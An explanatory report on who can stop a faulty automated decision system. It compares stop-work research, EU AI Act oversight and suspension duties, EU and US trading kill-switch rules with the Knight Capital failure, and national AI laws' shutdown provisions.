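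In *How are stop work decisions made?*, a Safety of Work podcast about the study, Havinga agreed that there are probably also many difficult decisions to stop. The host, David Provan, mentioned a pilot who decides not to take off with 300 passengers on board and an operator who shuts down a nuclear power station. Havinga suggested organising work so that fewer decisions become this hard. Suspending a large decision system would often be more like Provan's examples than like handing over a leaking pipe, because many people would notice the delay.

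### Informal stops and injuries

For the master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six employees with experience in safety-critical industries in Western Canada. Greenshields found that formal schemes could be counterproductive because they led to bureaucracy and possible reprimands. Workers often prevented harm by simply warning a colleague who was standing in a dangerous place.

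Six interviews cannot show how common this is, and the thesis title overstates what they support. But the finding fits what Havinga and colleagues saw among the repair crews. People may deal with danger by changing the work without announcing a formal stop, so a company that counts only formal stops would miss much of what its workers do about danger.

Informal action can also leave managers without a record. If a worker warns someone away from a moving load, the warning may prevent an injury, but managers may never learn that loads often pass through that area. But Greenshields found that when these warnings do enter the records, the organisation may treat them as near misses. Workers who expect an investigation after a friendly warning may prefer not to report it.

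None of these three studies measured whether stop-work policies reduce injuries. Havinga and colleagues discuss evidence on related training that teaches flight crews to work together and challenge their superiors. Some assertiveness courses made trainees more willing to speak up in exercises, but research on these training programmes as a whole had not found that they improved safety in aviation or elsewhere. Greater willingness to object is therefore weak evidence of fewer accidents, especially when measured only in a classroom.

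### What carries over to decision systems

A decision system differs from an assembly line or an oil platform in ways that affect whether a similar power would work.

| | Toyota assembly line | Offshore work | Automated decision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the hazard | A worker can often see or feel the fault | Some dangers are visible; others appear only on instruments | A reviewer may see one wrong output but not a higher error rate |
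| What a stop affects | Usually one segment of the line | The dangerous work | One type of case, one function or the whole system |
| When harm appears | At a later workstation or after the sale | Sometimes within seconds | Often after the case has left the reviewer |
| How work restarts | Someone pulls the cord again | One person determines that there is no danger | Someone has to find and correct the fault, then test the change |

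#### How visible the hazard is

The worker with the loose seatbelt fitting could show the problem to anyone who came. A reviewer can similarly show that a rule is wrong, but a raised error rate is harder to demonstrate. Eight bad HICO flags may justify a closer look at ACC's tool without justifying a halt.

Workers can pull Toyota's cord when they have this kind of doubt because a pull begins as a request for help. A decision system could begin the same way, with a reviewer reporting a suspected fault and someone examining it before the next group of decisions takes effect. Toyota also analyses how often problems occur and what kind they are, and an agency could do the same with reviewers' reports.

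A Toyota team leader can help fix a fitting at the workstation. The person who responds to a reviewer's report needs similar control over the tool, which in HICO's case means control over its prompts and selection criteria. Someone without that control can only give the reviewer a second opinion.

#### How local the stop can be

Toyota can stop one segment without immediately stopping the others. Some decision systems could similarly stop handling one type of case while continuing with the rest. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a day, and a suspected fault affects a type that makes up 5% of them. Halting that type would leave 50 cases a day to decide by hand, which one staff member could do at the pace assumed earlier. Halting the whole system would leave all 1,000, which would require 20 people.

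A local stop works only if the organisation can separate the affected cases. A fault noticed in one function may come from a date calculation that several functions share. If staff halt only that function, the others may continue to produce wrong decisions. Someone has to know which parts of the software depend on each other before anyone relies on a local stop.

Automated decision systems may also have an equivalent of Toyota's fixed position. If an agency sends its decisions in a nightly batch, it could hold the batch before any letters go out. Staff could finish the cases already on their desks, and the agency could cancel wrong decisions rather than reverse them later. A system that acts immediately on each case has no such point unless its designers add a delay.

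#### How soon the harm appears

The offshore rule applies to imminent danger. In a benefits agency, that condition would exclude most systematic errors, because a wrong payment decision rarely threatens anyone's life that day. A more useful threshold would also cover unlawful decisions and serious financial harm that staff could reasonably expect if the system kept running.

The person affected may still be harmed quickly. For example, a job seeker whose payment stops may be unable to pay the rent that week. But by then the reviewer has usually moved on to other cases and may never learn what happened. On a drilling platform, the people who can stop the work are often in danger themselves. A reviewer has less direct warning and less personal reason to act, so the organisation needs to send complaints, successful appeals and other later evidence to the people who monitor the system.

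#### How easily work restarts

A mistaken pull of Toyota's cord may take a few seconds of a team leader's attention. Even if the line stops, the people who can restart it are standing beside the car. Before a decision system can restart, someone may have to trace the fault through old records and test a correction on past cases. The two functions that Australia's employment department restarted in October 2026 had been off for more than a year.

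A short, local pause can reasonably require less evidence than a long suspension of the whole system, because it can be much easier to reverse. If someone halts new decisions for a few hours, investigates and finds no fault, the system can resume with the cases that have built up. Whether every reviewer should have even this limited power is a separate question.

The harm a stop could cause also depends on what the system does. If ACC stopped HICO, injured people would keep receiving their payments while staff manually chose which claims to review. If it stopped the separate model that fast-tracks new claims, injured people might wait longer for their first payment. An error in the first system might therefore justify a quicker stop than an equally common error in the second.

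The repair crews that Havinga and colleagues studied were more likely to continue an urgent job when no replacement crew was available. Reviewers would face similar pressure if a pause left people without money and nobody had time to decide their cases. In the example above, one trained person with a free day could handle the 50 cases by hand. Without that person, the reviewer would have to either let a suspected fault continue or add 50 people a day to the backlog.

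## What does the EU AI Act allow a human overseer to stop?

The US offshore rule gives everyone on a facility the authority to stop dangerous work, but the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, doesn't specify who inside a deployer's organisation may suspend a system. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make stopping possible, and the deployer to suspend the system if it may pose a serious enough risk. Most of these duties apply only from December 2027.

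"High-risk" is a legal category. Examples in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The category also includes certain systems that control access to essential public services, such as those that assess whether people qualify for benefits.

The Act covers only AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only carries out rules people have written generally falls outside this definition. The wrong deadline calculation in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework looks like an error in such a rule, so a European agency with similar software might have no duties under the Act.

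### Overriding and stopping under Article 14

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The first three are to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. The other two concern overriding and stopping:

- **Point (d):** The overseer can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
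- **Point (e):** The overseer can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (d) covers overriding an output and declining to use the system. Its phrase "particular situation" most naturally refers to the case at hand. The phrase could arguably also cover a persistent fault, which would let an overseer who found one set the system aside for every affected case, but that reading would largely duplicate point (e).

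Point (e) does not require a physical button. For a system that assesses benefit claims, a setting that sends all new claims to staff would probably count as a "similar procedure". The option to intervene in the system's operation could also cover turning off one function or excluding one type of case. The Act does not define a safe state or set out how much evidence an overseer needs before stopping the system. A safe state is harder to identify for a decision system than for a machine.

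Both points describe what the provider must make possible through the product's design. Neither expressly gives an employee the right to stop a system against the employer's wishes. The offshore rule, by contrast, requires the employer to give workers that authority.

Providers have to give overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". If a hospital's AI system for prioritising emergency patients stopped instantly, patients might wait without anyone assessing them, so the provider could reasonably design a gradual handover to staff instead. But a provider might also cite this qualifier to leave out a stop function merely because it is expensive to build. Article 14 limits this somewhat by requiring oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provision does not apply yet, so courts have not had the chance to settle what the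 qualifier permits.

Providers can meet the duty by building oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or by identifying measures for the deployer to put in place. For example, a provider might give an agency instructions for disconnecting the tool from the agency's case-management software. The stop would work only if the agency had staff who could carry out the instructions.

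Recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, adds that systems should, as appropriate, help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene, or to stop a system that does not perform as intended. This supports the view that overseers should decide for themselves whether to stop a system. But recitals only help courts interpret the law, and this one does not specify which overseer should decide.

Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act has no similar rule about how many people, or which ones, must be able to stop a system.

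### Who inside the deployer may press stop

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not spell out what that authority must cover, though an overseer who has to ask permission before stopping the system arguably lacks it. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff. An agency could let caseworkers override outputs but give only a senior manager access to the stop function, then argue that both had the authority their roles required.

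An overseer might not review individual cases at all. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the overall results maintain a set level of parity. Such an overseer may never see the case that would show a rule is wrong.

According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink's 2026 book chapter on Article 14 groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. By this standard, a stop button would not be enough for a caseworker who could not tell when to use it or had no time to investigate. Fink also cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

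In 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, Lena Enqvist published an article on its oversight provisions with the subtitle "What, When and by Whom?" Perez cites both Fink and Enqvist, and argues that work on human oversight examines people's roles in automated decisions but doesn't treat the stop itself as something the law must design. Perez also argues that provisions such as point (e) rarely settle who may stop a system, when they may stop it, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

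There is a case for letting deployers decide who may stop the whole system. A hospital department with two radiologists needs different arrangements from a national benefits agency with thousands of caseworkers. If the Act let every overseer stop the system, one caseworker's mistake could delay payments across a country. The agency also knows better than a legislator which of its staff understand the system and can organise the fallback.

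This is a good reason for the law not to dictate who holds the power, but the law could still require each deployer to name someone. The agency could then choose the person itself, and a caseworker who noticed a fault would know whom to call.

### When a deployer must suspend the system

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a system if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in it presenting a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. A serious incident, such as one that seriously harms someone's health, triggers a separate duty to report.

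The Act does not define "reason to consider", but it imposes duties on providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaches the Act. This wording suggests that an organisation can have reason to consider something without having reached that conclusion. An agency that ignored credible reports of a fault could not easily defend itself by saying that it never believed them. The word "may" lowers the standard of proof further. The resulting standard is close to the "reasonable concerns" on which the secretary of Australia's employment department acted.

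The risk must be serious enough, however. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the system must be capable of harming people's health, safety or fundamental rights to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or normal use. If a deployer accepts a system with a 2% error rate, and the errors are minor and easy to correct, those errors alone would probably not require suspension. A rise to 4.5% might, depending on how the errors affect people. A wrong rule would be hard to call acceptable if it denied benefits to everyone in a certain situation who was legally entitled to them.

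Article 26(5) requires the deployer to inform the provider and regulator "without undue delay", but does not expressly apply that deadline to suspending the system. Another part of Article 26 is stricter. If police do not get authorisation for a biometric search for a suspect in recorded material, they must stop using the system for that search "with immediate effect". A deployer that took weeks to suspend a dangerous system would struggle to show that it complied with Article 26(5), but might be able to defend a delay of a few days.

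The text refers only to suspending "the use of that system". Stopping the system for one type of claim could be enough if the remaining use no longer presented the risk, but the Act does not address partial suspension. Article 26 also sets no conditions for restarting.

The duty to suspend covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the provider's instructions. Read literally, it does not cover the risk created when an agency uses a system on a group of people the instructions exclude. The agency would still be breaching its general duty to follow the instructions, so it would have to stop using the system on that group.

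Banks and other financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor a system by complying with financial rules on internal governance. This provision mentions only monitoring, so a bank presumably still has to suspend a system that may present a risk. Police and other law enforcement authorities do not have to disclose sensitive operational data, but this doesn't exempt them from suspending a system.

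### What the provider and the regulator can stop

A deployer can suspend only its own use of a system, while the provider can act for every organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk, it must also investigate the causes immediately with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the regulator.

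Withdrawal alone does not affect an agency that already has the system, because it only prevents a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall covers measures to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. For software that runs on the provider's servers, a recall could simply mean turning off access.

The regulator can also step in. Under Article 79 of the Act, a regulator that has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk starts by evaluating whether the system complies with the Act. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal breaches such as missing paperwork.

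| Article | Situation | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system that presents a risk also breaches the Act | The regulator requires correction, withdrawal or recall; if that fails, it can restrict or prohibit the system |
| 80 | A provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk | The regulator requires the provider to meet the high-risk rules |
| 81 | Another country or the Commission disputes a national measure | The Commission decides whether the measure is justified |
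| 82 | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | The regulator requires measures to remove the risk |
| 83 | A high-risk system lacks, for example, its registration or technical documentation | The regulator requires correction; if the breach persists, it restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system |

These orders can apply to the agency as well as the company that built the system, because Articles 79 and 82 refer to the "relevant operator", and the Act defines operators to include deployers. Article 82 also lets the regulator demand changes even if a system has passed every required check.

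### A pattern of wrong refusals at a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country buys an AI system that recommends whether to approve claims for housing support. Caseworkers review some of the recommendations, and the rest take effect automatically. After an update, one caseworker sees six wrong refusals in two weeks. All six applicants had recently moved within the country, and the system had treated them as living abroad. Assume the Act's rules for high-risk systems already apply.

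The caseworker can approve the six claims. If the agency has made the caseworker an overseer, the provider must have made such overrides possible. The Act places no personal duty on the caseworker to report the pattern or stop the system, although whistleblower rules may protect someone who reports it. Whether the caseworker may stop the system depends on how the agency has divided oversight among its staff.

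The agency must suspend the system once it has reason to consider that the refusals may amount to a risk in the legal sense. The Act does not specify when one caseworker's knowledge counts as the agency's. If the caseworker tells nobody, the agency may plausibly say it had no reason to suspect a fault, but this is much harder to argue once the caseworker has reported the problem to a manager.

The manager could have someone search for other applicants who moved recently. The system's automatic logs would help, and Article 26 requires the agency to keep those under its control for at least six months. Suppose the search finds that the system has refused 300 such applicants since the update, and 280 of them qualified. The agency then has strong evidence of a systematic error that is depriving people of housing support. It should inform the provider and the regulator and suspend the system,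 at least for applicants who have moved.

The duty to stop the system falls on the agency as an organisation, but the Act does not require the agency to say in advance whether the caseworker, the manager, the head of technology or the agency's director may do so. If only the director can stop the system and the director is away, it may continue to refuse claims for days after the agency learns of the fault. The agency would be responsible for the delay, but the Act would give the caseworker no express right to stop the system.

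The agency also has to decide what happens to people who need support in the meantime. Article 26 does not require it to keep enough staff for a fallback. The agency would also have to reopen the 280 wrong refusals under national law.

The provider must investigate together with the agency. If it finds that the update made the system breach the Act, it must take corrective action and inform its other customers, who may have the same fault without having noticed it. The agency does not need to wait for the investigation before suspending the system, because its duty to suspend does not depend on the provider agreeing that there is a fault.

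**The regulator** can evaluate the system and, if it finds a breach, order the provider or the agency to act within 15 working days at most. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. Over 15 working days, a system that made 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 8%, as in the earlier example, would make 1,200 wrong decisions before any overrides. The agency is therefore much better placed than the regulator to stop the harm quickly.

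### When the provisions apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing standards and national enforcement bodies. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the same two dates for deployers' duties. The dates also apply to Article 20 because it is in the same chapter of the Act.

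The high-risk rules will generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits agency that introduced a system in 2026 and did not change its design could therefore have no duty under Article 26 to suspend it until August 2030.

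According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the regulators' powers under that article have applied since 2 August 2026. A regulator can already evaluate a system that seems to present a risk, but it has fewer grounds for finding a breach until most of the high-risk requirements take effect.

### Guidance and draft standards

Official guidance could clarify who should be able to stop a system. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on a group of provisions that includes Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow.

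Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including its internal governance arrangements. In November 2026 the Commission invited feedback on a draft template for the assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and the consultation runs until 15 January 2027. An agency could use the assessment to name the person who may suspend the system, and a question about this in the final template would prompt every deployer that must do the assessment to consider it.

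Technical standards are also unfinished. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write a standard on human oversight. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reported in May that drafts of three planned AI standards were open for public comment, while most of the standards were still in preparation.

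The standard on oversight appears to be one of the later ones. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, describes a first draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The May 2026 draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Oversight has moved to a separate part, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) lists as a new project approved in March 2026. That part is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may help providers design a stop function without settling which agency staff are allowed to use it.

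## Which rules name the person who must be able to stop a system?

The EU AI Act leaves each deployer to decide who may stop a system. Rules for automated trading require a firm to know who can cancel its orders and to keep that person reachable. Most other rules that require an organisation to stop a failing system do not specify who in the organisation can do so.

### The "kill functionality" in EU trading law

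In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets details of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets rules for firms that trade this way. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at one trading venue or several. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

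An unexecuted order is an offer that nobody has accepted. Suppose a faulty algorithm has placed 5,000 orders to buy shares, and other traders have accepted 1,200 of them. The kill functionality cancels the other 3,800. The firm still owns the shares it bought in the 1,200 completed trades, and the algorithm may keep placing new orders until someone shuts it down. Article 14 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system without disrupting the market.

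The firm must also be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, trading desk or client, so staff can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the regulation lets a firm combine switches and procedures across several systems instead of using a single physical button. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. A firm with five trading systems could have five people press five switches on one instruction, but it would presumably not comply if each of the five could refuse.

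### Who has access to it

Under Article 2 of the regulation, compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact with someone who does. They must also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. This requirement depends on each firm having given certain people access, but the regulation does not specify their job titles.

Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge traders when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. Even with that authority, a compliance officer without direct access to an algorithm must phone someone else and rely on them to stop it.

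Other provisions in the European Commission's regulation make it more likely that someone will act in time. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Firms must test their emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other. Firms also need a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and must test their disruption arrangements every year.

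Some stops need no human decision. A trading system must disable itself after an algorithm has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, and it must stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The rule is stricter about who may restart the system than about who may stop it, as on an offshore platform.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill functionality, which can protect the market even if a firm's stop has failed. The venue cancels a firm's orders if the firm asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or regulator has suspended trading.

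### The US market access rule

The main US rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), relies more on automatic limits. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5* requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only people and accounts the broker has authorised may use its trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

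The rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply, but it does not mention a kill switch or specify who should disconnect a faulty system. Certification gives the chief executive a reason to take the controls seriously, but it does not help a technician decide whether to disconnect a system that is losing money.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a large US broker, was subject to this rule when its order system failed on 1 August 2012. The account below is based on the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

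Knight used an automated router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July it installed new software on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new software then reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Orders with that setting worked correctly on seven servers, but on the eighth they started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

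The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and contained the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market. These resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

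#### What staff saw and tried

At the start of trading, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool did not sound alarms or display the limit for each account, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

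Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because new orders now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

| When | What was visible | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, from 27 July | One of the eight servers still had the old software | A second technician to check the installation |
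| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. on 1 August | 97 emails with an error message | A procedure for treating the emails as alerts |
| Start of trading | A rapidly growing position in one account | An automatic block on new orders at a preset limit |
| The next 45 minutes | Unwanted trades that continued during the repair | Guidance on when to disconnect the router |

Someone who understood the missed emails could have prevented the loss altogether. But once trading began, staff knew that something was badly wrong, and the missing guidance became the bigger problem. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its findings do not suggest that they asked for permission to disconnect it and were refused.

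Staff did not need to find the cause before stopping the router. A rule could have required them to disconnect it if a position exceeded a certain size and nobody could explain it within five minutes. If the losses grew evenly, at about $10 million a minute, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million. Disconnecting the router would also have delayed legitimate orders, since it handled at least 1% of US trading in listed shares, but that would have been a much smaller problem for Knight.

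An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some of one trading group's strategies.

The EU's kill functionality alone would not have been enough, because it cancels waiting orders, and Knight's router kept sending new ones that quickly became trades. The EU's requirement to disable a system after too many repetitions fits this fault better.

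Knight had an earlier warning about its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which the firm would have had strong reason to avoid even without the rule.

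### What supervisors have found since

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten trading firms followed Regulation 2017/589, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some had not clearly documented who was responsible for the controls, and some lists of algorithms omitted who was allowed to operate them.

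At some of the ten firms reviewed, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively. A compliance officer may be able to reach the person with the kill functionality, as the regulation requires, but not recognise when to call. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations, which are formal confirmations from a firm to the regulator, to make sure that two of the ten firms made progress. The sample is too small to show how common these weaknesses are.

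ESMA and national regulators carried out a larger check in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". ESMA now advises that traders should not be able to override the limits that block an order outright, and that any change to those limits should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff.

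The briefing also says that a firm should be able to suspend a bought or outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. This advice is not binding, but it would suit any public agency that buys a decision system, since an agency that has to ask its supplier to turn off a faulty tool does not really control when it stops. ESMA adds that the AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's provisions on stop buttons and suspension do not apply to it.

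More than a decade after Knight's failure, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reports similar problems in *Market Access Rule*, a topic in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some brokers set unreasonable capital limits or left certain order types out of their price controls. Others did not fully control the limits meant to stop their orders, because they relied on tools from suppliers or exchanges without understanding how the tools worked, or let an exchange set the limits by itself.

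### Forty AI governance instruments

Rules written specifically for AI are much less detailed about stopping. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding stop requirement. The survey does not cover every country, and it leaves out laws about older activities that now use AI, such as trading.

Of the seven rules, only the EU AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence can be used to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of a system.

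| Law | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly the deployer and its overseers | A high-risk system in use |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown | A system in use |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act; state agencies can require it | A system in use |
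| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT can order an end to a breach | An operator's provision of a system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal output or the service |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider must respond to major security threats; regulators can order a stop | The service |
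| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours | A licensee's use of the system |

The binding stop in California's law is narrow. If a licensee changes a generative AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that company's licence, but every other licensee can keep using the system.

The other 33 instruments either do not address stopping or do not require it. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, discuss delaying or withholding the development or release of a model, but according to Perez none of them commits the company to being able to stop a model already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but has not become law, would require large developers to have that ability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order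 a shutdown.

#### Vietnam

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the survey's most complete national law on who must stop a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly use technical measures to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, even if the company has not failed to act.

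In Vietnam, deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help put it right. If a benefits office found that a system it had bought was wrongly refusing claims, it would have to report a serious incident, but the explicit duty to suspend the system would fall on the developer and provider. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the deployer must suspend its own use.

The law also requires an incident to have occurred, which could be too late when staff spot a fault before it does serious harm. Systems that were already running when the law took effect are a temporary exception. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During this period, the state authority can have them suspended or shut down if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has happened.

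#### South Korea

Article 60 of South Korea's older law lets the head of a central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever develops, uses or provides the system must comply unless they have good cause not to.

Like the US offshore rule, this would exclude most wrong decisions about benefits or credit. The law also does not ensure that a shutdown will work, because the Minister of Science and ICT may only recommend that companies adopt emergency shutdown measures. An agency head could therefore request a shutdown from a company that has not built a way to carry it out. Perez doubts that the power would be useful in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated organisation to support it.

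The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does little to solve this. The minister can order a company to end or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Emergency shutdown appears only once in the Act, in a provision on research funding.

Both Korean laws name senior officials outside the organisation that runs the system. Neither law gives an employee who notices a fault the power to stop the system, so the employee would still need a way to reach those officials.

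### Rules for public agencies

Governments can also set rules for their own systems without passing an AI law. In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21*, last updated in May 2026, describes the memorandum as current policy.

OMB's memorandum sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) defines as uses that need extra care because they could affect people's rights or safety. If such a system does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system.

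The memorandum places these duties on the agency, but it gives the Chief AI Officer the power to let a system continue. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, an agency must safely discontinue noncompliant AI unless that officer waives one or more of the requirements. The agency must publish the waiver, so outsiders can at least see that someone chose to keep the system running.

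The Chief AI Officer is another obvious candidate to order a stop, but has conflicting responsibilities. The White House describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and asks them to promote the adoption of lower-risk AI while reducing the risks of higher-impact systems. An officer judged mainly by how much AI the agency adopts would have a reason to grant a waiver.

Canada had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, because a proposed law failed in 2025. Its federal departments instead follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an administrative rule that took effect in 2019. The directive's original text made a senior official, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, responsible for meeting its requirements, such as assessing the system's impact and monitoring its results. It also prepared departments for a stop by requiring backup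 arrangements in case higher-impact systems became unavailable, but it did not specify when the official should order one.

### Why trading rules can be more specific

A trading firm can often measure a fault in money within seconds. Staff at Knight could see an unexplained position growing, and a simple limit would have shown that it was too large. By contrast, a wrongly refused benefit claim may look normal until an appeal succeeds months later, so it is hard to set a numerical limit for such errors before anyone has counted them.

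Trading is so fast that firms must also decide in advance who can stop a system. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A benefits agency usually has hours or days to respond, so its managers can more easily assume that they will work out who is responsible when a problem arises.

Cancelling an order is also clearly defined. The order disappears before anyone has traded on it, and other firms can keep trading. But if an agency stops a system that decides benefit claims, people may wait for money they need. The nearest equivalent to an unexecuted order is a decision the agency has made but not yet sent.

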